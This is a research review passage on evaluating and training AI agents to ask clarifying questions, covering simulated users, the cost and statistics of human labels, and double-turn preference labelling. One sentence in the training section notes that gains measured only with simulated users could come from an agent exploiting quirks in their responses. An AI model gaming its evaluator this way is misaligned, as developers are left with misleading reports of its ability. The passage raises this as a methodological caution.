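A simulated user who always answers correctly makes asking look too valuable. In the parser example, the question was worth 3 points with a developer who always supplied the right fallback value, and 1.8 with one who knew it only 60% of the time. With a 2-point penalty for asking, asking the first developer gains 1 point on average, but asking the second loses 0.2. An agent tuned on a simulated user like the first developer would ask the second one too often.

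Simulated users can add to the problem by volunteering information the agent didn't ask for. In an example from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, an agent building a house-hunting website asked which platform to use. The simulated user answered and also gave the site's name and plans for publishing it. The real user had given the name two messages after the opening request, and the plans later still. The agent therefore got from one question what would have taken several exchanges with the real user.

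Giving too much information in the opening message has the opposite effect. If the simulated developer mentions null from the start, an agent that would have asked about it does no better than one that never asks. Strict disclosure rules prevent this, but they can make the simulated user less forthcoming than a real colleague, as in HiL-Bench.

Most simulated users also never tire of answering, so they don't show how much questions burden real people. When M R and colleagues gave simulated users limited patience, the share of hidden details their trained assistant recovered fell from 78.2% to 69.1%. But they drew each user's patience at random, regardless of what the assistant asked, so a pointless or long question used up no more of it than any other. An agent can't learn from such users which questions people find annoying.

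### Finding out whether a simulator is any good

Researchers need a way to detect these problems before they rely on a simulator. Lu and colleagues have a language model check whether each message fits the simulated user's profile, goal and knowledge. But a message can fit all three and still differ from what a person would write.

In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, from UCLA and the AI evaluation company Arena, tested whether such checks catch bad simulators. They based simulated users on recorded sessions and ran each simulation with and without a deliberate defect. There were ten defects:

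- Two made the simulated user judge agents unfairly, either by favouring one agent or by treating the real user's dissatisfaction with an earlier agent as a permanent trait.
- Three changed how the session unfolded. The simulated user approved broken work, stopped early, or gave all the requirements at the start.
- Five changed the user's goal, constraints, writing style, language or role. In the last case, the simulated user helped to debug the agent's work.

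A set of checks counted as catching a defect if at least one of its scores reliably fell. Of four earlier sets, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together caught six defects each, *VISTA* caught five, and the behavioural index from Zhou, Sun and colleagues caught none. All four missed favouritism towards one agent. When every simulated user in a group approved broken work, *VISTA* almost always scored that group higher than a normal one, possibly because polite approval fitted the users' profiles well.

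Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose evaluating simulators at three levels. The first ranks agents by how simulated users react to them and compares this with a ranking based on real users. The second compares groups of simulated and real users on the kinds of requests they make, the length of their messages, their reactions to errors, and how much of the information they provide. The third checks whether each simulated user keeps the original person's goal, constraints and manner.

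Together, these checks caught all ten defects, but the rule for counting a defect as caught was lenient, and the same researchers designed both the defects and the checks. When only half the users in a group approved broken work, the second-level scores did no better than chance at identifying the group. The checks were also poor at filtering individual sessions. A threshold that let through 5% of the sessions with third-level defects let through only 10% of the normal simulated ones.

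The researchers tested six simulators on 351 real sessions, and none did best at all three levels. SimulatorArena's simulator came closest to real users' ranking of nine agents. Its rank correlation of 0.67 means that it ordered about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents the same way users did. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like real users as a group but ordered only about 26 pairs correctly. The simulator from *MIMESIS* had the lowest overall score, although it was trained to behave realistically.

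### Uses the evidence supports

With simulated users, a developer can change an agent's instructions and repeat the test with the same hidden facts and disclosure rules, whereas a person who has already done the task knows what the agent will ask. Simulated users also allow much larger tests. Zhou, Sun and colleagues collected 495 sessions with people, but running each of their 31 simulators once on every task produces more than 5,000.

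The evidence for replacing people with simulated users is strongest when testing a specific ability under fixed rules, such as an agent's ability to notice a missing fact, ask for it and use the answer. The simulated user must follow its rules accurately, but it doesn't have to sound like a person. Results from *MultiVerse* and CalOp suggest that a carefully restricted model can usually follow its rules this well.

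Simulated users can also reveal large differences. The main finding of *From Questions to Decisions* is that first plans are unworkable far more often when the agent has to ask for the facts than when it doesn't. This was true both with people (32.9% against 6.3%) and with the default simulator (48.5% against 3.0%). But when two agents are only a few points apart, changing the simulator could reverse their ranking.

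Training with simulated users can also produce agents that work better with people. The assistant trained by M R and colleagues helped 76 people match target images more closely, with fewer questions and in less time, than the original model did. The test with people makes this result convincing, because an improvement measured only with simulated users could have come from exploiting quirks in their responses.

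The evidence doesn't support using simulated users to predict an agent's success rate with customers, how many questions users will tolerate, or how much effort answering them will take. To estimate these, developers need to run some of the same tasks with people from the groups that will use the agent. Seshadri and colleagues also recommend reporting results from several simulators, which would at least show how much a score depends on the model simulating the user.

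## Budgeting human labels and study sessions

A developer who tests mostly with simulated users still has to pay for some sessions with people. The budget has to cover participants who use the agent, raters who judge the sessions, and the work of writing and checking tasks. It also has to allow time for results to come in. The burden that the agent's questions put on users in everyday use is separate from this budget.

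### What people's time costs

Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, recommends paying them at least £9 ($12) an hour and requires at least £6 ($8), according to its page *What is your pricing?* Universities and non-profits pay Prolific a fee of one third on top of participants' pay, and companies pay about 43%. A 15-minute session at the recommended minimum costs a university £3.00 and a company £3.21. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a rival service, closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Pricing* page, so budgets based on its 20% fee are out of date.

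For their experiment on clarifying questions, Zheng and colleagues paid Prolific participants £3 plus a £0.20 bonus for a median of 17 minutes, or about £11 an hour. Of the 188 people who finished, eight failed attention checks. If all 188 received the base payment, the study cost about £800 including Prolific's academic fee, or roughly £1.50 for each recommendation that a usable participant reviewed.

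Software experts cost far more. METR (2026), a research organisation that studies AI capabilities, paid experienced open-source developers $150 an hour in early 2025 and $50 an hour in a study that began in August 2025. Rates for legal experts vary even more. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports typical pay of $100 to $150 an hour, while *LexPilot* (2026), a test of how models handle incomplete legal requests, paid two people with Chinese master's degrees in law $15 an hour.

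The time each item takes matters as much as the hourly rate. The table adds figures from three other studies. Students labelled documents for *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), and engineers compared pairs of plans and code for testing agents in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026). *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates how long people would take to do tasks designed for web agents.

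| Work | Time per item | Hourly pay | Pay per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a legal request is complete (*LexPilot*) | 1.1 minutes | $15 | $0.28 |
| Writing a legal request (*LexPilot*) | 6 minutes | $7 | $0.70 |
| Labelling a document (*From Variance to Invariance*) | 4 or 10 minutes | €18.30 | €1.22 or €3.05 |
| Doing a web agent's task by hand (*The Hard Part Comes After Search*) | 3 hours | $15 (assumed) | $45 |
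| Comparing two ways of testing an agent (*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*) | 68 minutes | $50–150 (METR's rates) | $57–170 |

An expert can tell in about a minute whether a request is missing something, but judging technical work can take more than an hour. Each of the engineers also needed two hours of training before starting.

Building the tasks can cost more than running them. If auditing each of HiL-Bench's 300 tasks took half an hour per round, five rounds at $50 an hour would cost $37,500.

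Delay is harder to budget for. In *Get expert human feedback, fast*, Prolific promises the first responses within hours, but a full set of careful labels takes longer. For *CEI* (2026), a test of whether models understand implied meanings, each annotator worked for about an hour, but collecting the labels took 12 days. Settling disagreements took another eight hours, spread over three days. Running the language models on the same test took 2.5 hours and cost about $15. With delays this long, a developer who changes an agent every week could receive ratings of an outdated version.

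### How many sessions a comparison needs

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, gives a formula for the approximate number of sessions per agent:

*n* = 16*s*² / *d*²

Here *s*² is the variance of the outcome and *d* is the difference the study should be able to detect. With this many sessions, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d* and a 5% chance of a false positive if the agents are equally good.

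The 16 comes from the standard error of the difference between two averages, √(2*s*²/*n*). An observed difference counts as significant if it is at least about 2 standard errors from zero. For the observed difference to reach that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference *d* must be 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting *d* equal to 2.84 standard errors and solving for *n* gives roughly 16*s*²/*d*².

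If each session either succeeds or fails, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the sessions succeed. Detecting a five-point difference around that level takes 16 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 1,600 sessions per agent. At £3 a session, comparing two agents costs £9,600. A ten-point difference needs 400 sessions per agent and costs £2,400. The smallest difference a study can reliably detect with 165 sessions per agent is about 16 points. Each group of people in the τ-bench study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues was that size.

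Testing both agents on the same tasks can lower the bill. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each task and analysing the differences. Some tasks are hard for both agents, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty. If the two agents' scores have a correlation of *r*, the number of tasks falls to 16*s*²(1 − *r*)/*d*². With *r* = 0.5, the five-point comparison needs 800 tasks, each done once with each agent, so it takes 1,600 sessions in total and costs £4,800. (Miller's own example puts the reduction in variance at that correlation at a third, but the paper's formula gives a half.)

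With pass-or-fail scores, the saving depends on how often the two agents get different results. The figure of 800 tasks applies when the agents differ on about a quarter of tasks, with only the first agent succeeding on 15% and only the second on 10%. Far fewer tasks are needed to detect a change to an agent that fixes 5% of tasks and breaks none. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) puts the number at 157 and calculates that a study with 60 tasks would detect such an improvement only 8% of the time.

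Pairing works less well when people take part. People remember a task they have already done, so a different person should use the second agent for the same task. Differences between the two people then add noise that the subtraction can't remove. A small pilot can measure the actual correlation before the developer assumes it is 0.5.

Repeating tasks also reduces noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that a model's run-to-run variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging repeated runs can reveal much smaller differences. Repeats cost little when software plays the user, but with people each one is another paid session. In one of Miller's examples, tasks range evenly from impossible to trivial, and running each task twice cuts the variance by a third, as much as adding 50% more tasks would. In that case, for a single agent, repeating tasks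 is cheaper only if building a new task costs more than running a session.

Having each participant complete several sessions reduces recruitment, but one person's sessions tend to have similar outcomes. If each person completes three sessions and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 1.6 times as large as it would be if the sessions were independent, so the number of sessions needed per agent rises from 1,600 to 2,560. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping can understate the standard error by a factor of three.

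### Correcting many model scores with a few human ones

A company with a deployed agent may already have thousands of logged sessions, so its main expense is rating them. A language model can score them all cheaply, but its scores may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to measure that bias on a small sample and subtract it:

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ᵢ − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*ⱼ − *Y*ⱼ)

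The left-hand average is the model's score *f* over all *N* sessions. The right-hand average is the amount by which *f* exceeds the human rating *Y* over the *n* sessions that people also rated. Suppose the model marks 62% of 5,000 sessions as successful. In a random sample of 200, it marks 63% as successful and human raters mark 55%, so the model's rate is 8 points too high. The corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54%.

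The variance of the estimate is

Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*f* − *Y*)/*n*

If the scores have a variance of 0.25 and the disagreement between model and raters has a variance of 0.10, the variance of the estimate is 0.25/5,000 + 0.10/200 = 0.00055. Matching that precision with human ratings alone would take 0.25/0.00055, or about 455 sessions. The formula treats the 200 and the 5,000 as separate sets, but here the 200 are among the 5,000, so the exact figure is nearer 470. Adding the model's scores to the 200 human ratings reduces the 95% margin of error from 6.9 points to 4.6. If a rating takes ten minutes at $50 an hour, 200 ratings cost about $1,700 and 455 cost about $3,800.

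More logged sessions would add little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 ratings. Even with unlimited logged sessions, the 200 ratings would give an estimate only as precise as one from 500 ratings.

The example assumes a good model. With yes-or-no scores, a disagreement variance of 0.10 means the model and the raters disagree on about one session in ten. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with only 68% of people's preferences between chatbot replies. If a model disagreed with raters that often about whether sessions succeeded, the estimate would be worse with its scores than without them.

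A refinement called power tuning prevents this by giving the model's scores less weight when they predict the ratings poorly. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the resulting number of equivalent human ratings as

*n* / (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *n*/*N*))

where *ρ* is the correlation between the model's scores and the raters'. The table applies both formulas to 200 ratings and 5,000 scored sessions, assuming that half the sessions succeed and the model errs equally often in each direction.

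| Model and raters disagree on | Worth without tuning | Worth with tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of sessions | 833 | 899 |
| 10% | 455 | 519 |
| 20% | 238 | 306 |
| 32% | 153 | 230 |

Arawjo recommends using a model judge only if *ρ*² is at least 0.4, and abandoning it below 0.2. The 10% row has a *ρ*² of 0.64, and the 32% row has 0.13.

The most important assumption is that the 200 sessions are a random sample of the 5,000. A sample of sessions that users complained about, or that were short enough to rate quickly, would measure the wrong bias. The developer also shouldn't adjust the scoring model using the same 200 ratings, because the model would then make fewer mistakes on those sessions than on the rest. Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 human labels for each agent, since the method becomes unreliable with very few.

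The correction also treats the raters' judgements as correct, so it can't remove a bias that outside raters share, nor can it make simulated sessions more like real ones.

The correction is still needed when the model agrees closely with the raters. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. A judge can rank sessions much as people do and still favour one of the agents being compared. In one constructed example, a judge that favoured long answers hid the benefit of a plainer writing style. Its raw scores put the plainer version behind by 0.08 points out of 25. After correction with 15 human labels per version, that version was 1.43 points ahead, close to the true gain of 1.5. A judge that rewards every question could similarly distort a comparison between an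 agent that asks and one that guesses, so raters need to label sessions from both agents.

### Choosing which cases people rate

Random sampling uses many human labels on easy cases. Uncertainty sampling sends raters the cases where the model is least certain. If a model judge assigns a 95% probability that one session went well and a 52% probability that another did, the rater gets the second one.

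*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) uses a version of this to learn how someone weighs competing goals in a design problem. The system keeps many guesses about the person's priorities and checks which of two designs would be better under each guess. If one design is better under a share *p* of the guesses, the pair scores min(*p*, 1 − *p*), and the system asks about the pair with the highest score. It can ask for a quick comparison or ask a more demanding question about how much a design would have to change to be equally good. It chooses the type of question that it expects to give more information per unit of cost. The demanding type made up 20% of its questions on an easy problem and 35% on a hard one. Raters of agents could similarly give quick verdicts on most sessions and detailed corrections on a few, but Burnat tested the system only with simulated decision-makers.

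Choosing hard cases is fine for training data, which doesn't have to be representative, but using the same labels to measure the agent's success rate can bias the estimate. Suppose a model judge overestimates the success rate by 5 points on 4,000 clear sessions and by 20 points on 1,000 unclear ones. Its average error is 8 points. If the developer corrects the judge using 200 human labels, all from unclear sessions, they will subtract 20 points and understate the success rate by 12.

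Weighting fixes this if every session had a known chance of being picked, but it can't account for a group that had no chance. With 100 labels from each group, each label from an unclear session represents 10 sessions and each label from a clear one represents 40. The weighted error is then (1,000 × 20 + 4,000 × 5)/5,000, which is the correct 8 points.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows how to divide human labels between groups of items when a model predicts human ratings better in some groups than in others. In one example, a model scores 1,000 items and the researcher wants the precision of 200 human ratings. The model predicts human ratings well in one half (*ρ*² = 0.8) and poorly in the other (0.3). The plan that needs the fewest ratings has people rate 33 items from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in total. By the same formula, sampling both halves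 at the same rate takes about 101, so sampling them unevenly saves only about seven ratings. Kim's largest saving over equal-rate sampling is 12.9%, and the saving is barely above 2% when the model is only somewhat better in one group. For most evaluations, a plain random sample is probably worth the few extra ratings.

The statistics become harder if the choice of what to rate next depends on earlier ratings, for example if a developer keeps sampling whichever pair of agents looks closest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods don't account for this, and develops one that does.

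Participants can also skew a study's results by choosing what to take part in. METR's study randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task they submitted, but 30% to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR thinks its results therefore understate how much AI speeds developers up, and that the cut in pay probably made the problem worse. A study of clarifying questions could have a similar problem if the people who find the questions most tiresome leave before rating them.

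### Asking for help when training stalls

Human labels can also be rationed over time. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe SPARQ, a method that asks a human trainer for help only when learning has stopped or gone backwards. At each step of training:

1. The agent proposes an action, and SPARQ estimates recent progress from the average reward or the distance to the goal.
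2. SPARQ requests help if progress has dropped by more than a set threshold, or if there has been no improvement for *P* steps. It does so only if some of the budget of *B* requests is left and a waiting period since the last request has passed.
3. If it requests help, the trainer's action replaces the agent's, the remaining budget falls by one and the waiting period restarts. Otherwise the agent carries out its own action.
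4. The agent learns from the result. Its reward is the task's reward, plus a multiple of the trainer's feedback, minus a fixed cost if it asked.

Muraleedharan and Anamika suggest setting *P* to one or two times the length of a typical attempt and adjusting the waiting period until the rate of requests fits the budget.

The SPARQ experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to reach and grasp a cube placed at random on a table. Each method trained for 50,000 steps.

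| When the agent got help | Success rate | Share of budget used | Return after query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

SPARQ performed as well as constant help with half as many requests, but asking at random also matched constant help and used slightly fewer requests than SPARQ. Muraleedharan and Anamika say the task was so simple that help was useful at almost any time, and that SPARQ learned more steadily and spread its requests more evenly. They didn't repeat the experiment across several random starting points, so the small differences between SPARQ and random asking may be chance. No method used more than 27% of the budget, so the test doesn't show how well SPARQ performs when help is scarce.

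For a language agent, a developer could apply the same idea by buying another batch of ratings only when success on a fixed set of tasks stops improving. This measure would be noisier than a robot's distance from a cube, and a run of difficult tasks could look like a stall. The ratings would also come mostly from periods when the agent was struggling, so the developer would need a separate random sample to measure how good it had become. Any trial should compare this approach with random requests, since SPARQ has not yet clearly beaten them.

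## Preference labels based on what happens after the question

Most preference labels are single-turn preferences, meaning that the rater compares two candidate replies to the same conversation without seeing what happens next. In the parser example, one reply might be a finished parser that returns an empty string on failure, while the other asks what the parser should return. The finished parser looks like a completed job, but the question's value lies entirely in a better parser that the rater won't see.

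Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that this is why language models so often guess what people mean. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, they proposed double-turn preferences, which raters assign after the user has answered the clarifying question and the model has replied again.

### Whether raters mark questions down

The best evidence from human labels is mixed. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven preference datasets for consistent differences between the two replies in a pair. They used a language model to describe each difference and a regression to estimate how much it changed a reply's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

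In HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, replies that gave direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions won about 7 percentage points more often. In PRISM, where people discussed contentious topics with many models, replies that asked a follow-up question won about 5 points less often. But on Reddit, replies without follow-up questions did 9 points worse. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous models, the estimates were small, with some positive and some negative.

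Raters may also object more to low-effort questions than to questions in general. In HH-RLHF, replies that avoided generic "tell me more" questions did 4 points better, and replies with specific details, including targeted clarifying questions, did 6 points better. Some of these smaller estimates may be noise, and all are correlations. Movva and colleagues also left out requests with objectively correct answers, such as coding problems, so the results don't cover tasks like the parser.

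*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by a language model instead of people. Of the preferred replies, 13.8% contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. These figures include all questions, not just clarifying ones.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on those labels and compared its messages with what human supporters wrote at the same points in emotional support conversations. As preference training went on, the model agreed less with people about when to clarify, but it didn't clarify less often. Clarifying questions made up 0.5% of its messages before preference training and 0.9% after, a difference within the margin of error. The figure for human supporters was 3.1%.

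Shaikh and colleagues also tested Llama models that other researchers had trained on human feedback. Their use of clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements fell by an average of 7% with one training method and 12% with another. This is closer to direct evidence about human labels, but it doesn't separate clarifying questions from the other two behaviors.

Language models that act as raters show a clearer bias against clarifying questions. In *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a model scored replies to underspecified requests, giving an average of 8.48 out of 10 to those that covered several possible meanings and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification. In six cases from WildBench, a benchmark scored by a language model, one of the competing models asked for clarification, and the model that asked lost five of the six.

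They also examined cases where human raters disagreed, and found that an underspecified request contributed to about a fifth of them. Reward models, which learn to predict raters' preferences, favoured one reply about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. This removes useful information from training, because disagreement over what a request means can signal that the model should ask a clarifying question.

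*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on answers that did or did not express uncertainty. All the models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged ones, and their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hedged one. A clarifying question also expresses uncertainty, so reward models might score it lower for the same reason, but the paper didn't test questions.

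Some preference labels therefore penalize clarifying questions. These labels may explain most of the under-asking in current products, but this is still unproven, and Zhang, Knox and Choi call it speculation. Standing instructions also affect how often agents ask, as Trinh and colleagues found with Codex.

### Labelling the outcome

The double-turn method works as follows:

1. The model produces several candidate replies to one request, including clarifying questions and a direct answer.
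2. Several people who might have sent the request answer each question according to what they meant.
3. The model reads each person's answer and writes its next response.
4. Each person checks whether that response is what they wanted. They check the direct answer in the same way.
5. Each candidate's score is the share of people who ended up with the right result. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.
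6. The ranking gives pairs of better and worse replies, which developers can use for ordinary preference training.

Suppose three developers send the same request for a parser. When parsing fails, one wants it to return null, one wants an empty string and one wants a special error object. The agent's best guess is null.

| Candidate reply | Wants null | Wants an empty string | Wants an error object | Score |
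|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parser that returns null | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1/3 |
| "What should it return on failure?" | Right | Right | Right | 3/3 |
| "Should it return null or an empty string?" | Right | Right | Wrong | 2/3 |
| "Which team will maintain it?" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1/3 |

The third developer can only answer "neither" to the multiple-choice question, and the agent then guesses wrong. The question about the team changes nothing, so the agent writes null for everyone. That question ties with the finished parser and loses.

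A single-turn rater could get part of this ranking right. The developer who wants an empty string might notice that the finished parser returns null and reject it. But the rater would have to imagine the outcome of each of the three questions, whereas the double-turn method lets raters see those outcomes.

The labels also depend on what the model does with the answers. If it asks the open question and then writes null for everyone, the score falls to 1/3 and the question loses to the direct answer. This is reasonable, since a question the agent can't use only wastes the user's time. But the same question could deserve the opposite label a few months later, when a better model can use the answer.

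The tie rule gives almost no weight to the user's attention. If 99 of 100 developers want null, the finished parser scores 99% and the open question scores 100%, so the question ranks higher even though 99 developers gave answers that didn't improve their result. If a correct parser is worth 10 points, asking gains an average of 0.1 points per developer. Subtracting a 1-point penalty for asking before ranking the replies would reverse the label.

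Double-turn labels also take more work. In Zhang, Knox and Choi's experiments, each request had six candidate questions and one direct answer. A person labelling them all would have to write replies to the six questions and judge seven final responses.

### Results from 2024

Zhang, Knox and Choi used no raters for this work. They based the labels on answers that several people had already recorded for each factual question in existing datasets, sometimes for different readings of the question. They treated each answer as what one user wanted. A language model played that user in every exchange and could see the wanted answer when it replied to the clarifying question.

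They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation (DPO) and tested them on 1,960 questions, about 60% of which were ambiguous. The scores below are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which measure how well the final answers match the ones the users wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
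| Always asks, trained by imitation | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained with a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained with double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained with double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Double-turn labels beat the single-turn reward model by 4 to 6 points, the basis for the paper's headline figure of 5%. Part of this improvement may come from labels that fit the task better, rather than from the extra turn. The reward model was a general one trained on 3.8 million comparisons of chatbot replies, whereas the double-turn labels used the expected answers to the training questions.

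Clarifying questions helped even when a request had only one meaning. On those requests, Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 with direct answers to 38.3 with double-turn training. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that questions can help a model recover the right answer in general. However, unlike most people who ask factual questions, the simulated users already knew the answers. The researchers rejected replies that contained the answer, but other replies could still have given hints. This is less of a problem for the parser, because the developer does know the fallback value.

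The models that could choose whether to ask a question asked one on 56% to 61% of requests. They scored well below the models that always asked, though they interrupted fewer users. The paper reports a 3% improvement over existing methods in judging when to ask. The Llama 2 version correctly identified when a direct answer was enough 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% and 57.7% for two existing methods.

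It did worse at matching people's judgements of which requests were ambiguous. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% expected from asking equally often at random, while a separate classifier reached 59.0%. The labels partly explain this, because they reward a question only if the model can use the reply to give a better answer. These results come from old, small models answering short factual questions, so they are weak evidence of how much double-turn labels would help a current agent that writes code.

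### Learning from whole conversations

Other methods score longer conversations or use the outcome differently. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to ask about people's preferences before helping with everyday tasks. A simulated user had a detailed persona, such as a bistro owner in Brooklyn, that the model couldn't see. GPT-4, which could see the persona, wrote an ideal response to the task.

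For each task and persona, the model held ten conversations of up to three questions. The researchers kept the conversation that led the original model to assign the highest probability to GPT-4's response. They then trained the model to imitate the questions in that conversation, and repeated the process. Unlike preference training, this method uses no examples of bad questions.

After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final responses to the original's on 72% of tasks. The figure was 65% or lower when a different model played the user, so some of the improvement was specific to the simulated user from training.

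Andukuri and colleagues also had to preserve the model's ability to answer. When they trained it only on questions, it kept asking questions instead of answering, and its win rate fell. When they trained it on GPT-4's ideal responses, it made up preferences that the user had never mentioned, because those responses used persona details that the conversation hadn't revealed. They avoided both problems by training the model on its own responses, written after the best conversations.

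Zhang, Knox and Choi also tried scoring a question by how probable it makes the right answer. On all three models, this did 0.6 to 5.6 points worse than checking whether the model gave the right answer.

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), which starts from conversations labeled with whether the assistant should ask or answer at each point. For every correct reply, a language model writes a losing reply that does the opposite. The model being trained also writes its own reply. If it asks when it should answer, or the reverse, its reply becomes the losing example. Otherwise, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the result determines whether the model's reply wins or loses.

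In one example, a user asks for a company's total liabilities, and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. A model trained by imitation gives the 2019 figure. The ACT model asks which year the user means and then gives the correct figure for 2018.

Trained on only 50 conversations about financial tables, ACT scored 82.2 out of 100 for choosing between asking and answering, compared with 69.0 for imitation. Its answers after a clarifying question scored 57.2, compared with 43.5 for imitation. When Chen and colleagues removed the simulated continuation, the first score dropped only slightly, to 81.4, but the second fell to 50.1. Simulating the continuation therefore mainly taught the model to use the answers it received. With 250 conversations, ACT's lead over imitation shrank to about 3 points on the first score and 5 on the second.

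ACT also assumes there is a correct choice at each point. Chen and colleagues call this their biggest limitation, because a mistaken label can teach the model to ask unnecessary questions. IGLU's annotators had low agreement about which instructions were ambiguous, which suggests that people would often dispute such labels.

### Rewards from simulated futures

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating several ways the conversation could continue and averaging the results:

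score of a reply = average over futures of (task success − length penalty + interactivity)

Task success depends on the final document, program or answer. The length penalty grows with the amount of text in the conversation, up to 1. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. Developers can use the scores to choose examples for imitation, rank replies for preference training, or reward the model in reinforcement learning.

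A coding example shows the problem with single-turn labels. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply contains finished code that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other reply asks which method to use and how to handle errors. A model judging only the helpfulness of the next reply preferred the code. A check of task success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the simulation ran for two or three more turns, the question scored much higher. This is only one example, and the judge was a language model.

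Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way on writing, coding and mathematics with a simulated user. Their most interactive version passed 13.0% of coding tests, compared with 9.3% for the original model and 11.0% for the original model when instructed to ask more. In mathematics, the most interactive version scored 16.5%, compared with 11.0% for the original model and 12.5% with the instructions.

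The coding version also asked more clarifying questions on a reading test it hadn't trained on. It asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on about 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. The increase may be partly due to the interactivity score, which can reward a question for being engaging even if the answer isn't needed.

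In a study with 201 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, each participant wrote a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model instructed to ask more questions, or the trained model. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time spent by 10.4% compared with the original. Participants also spent 15.6% less time with it than with the instructed model, which often asked unnecessary questions. One participant complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

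This is better evidence than a score from simulated users, but every conversation had to last at least eight turns, so an assistant that needed fewer questions couldn't finish early. Participants also rated the quality of their own documents, and the study didn't test whether they overlooked more errors after answering questions, as people did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

### Work since CollabLLM

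*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned one Gemma model to ask a series of questions about a user's preferences and another to play the user. Fine-tuning the questioner raised ROUGE, a measure of overlapping wording, from 0.40 to 0.68, and BLEU, a similar measure, from 0.28 to 0.49. The paper interprets these gains as evidence that the fine-tuned model's questions were better at drawing out the personal information needed for a user profile. The scores don't measure how much that information improved a recommendation or a piece of work.

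*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) separates the decision to ask from the quality of the answer that follows. It finds that answering well after the user clarifies remains the bottleneck, which fits the results from ACT. A developer who measures only whether a trained model asks at the right times could miss most of the remaining failures.

The behaviour hasn't yet become common, according to *Let Me Clarify* (2026), which describes clarifying questions as still scarce in practice.

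### Developers' written rules

A developer can also change preference labels by telling raters when a question is the right reply. In their published guidelines for model behavior, OpenAI and Anthropic both treat asking a question as having a drawback.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. They should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless the task is too ambiguous or the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks that an agent carries out alone. It encourages Claude to find a way to ask while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and easy to reverse. It also calls for special caution before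 destructive actions.

These rules could lead to different labels for the parser. A rater following OpenAI's default might prefer a parser that returns null, with a note about the assumption. If the rater knows that a wrong value would silently create false records, they would prefer the question under the exception for serious mistakes. Under Anthropic's guidance, the best reply might be to ask about the fallback value and write the rest of the parser in the meantime, but a rater who has to choose between a question and finished code can't select that.

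Rules like these can stop raters from marking down every question for being incomplete. But a rater still has to know the stakes, and a rule can't show whether the agent will use the answer. A developer could use written rules for most labels and have raters play out the conversation in a smaller sample, particularly where raters disagree about what the request means.

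## Rewards for asking in reinforcement learning

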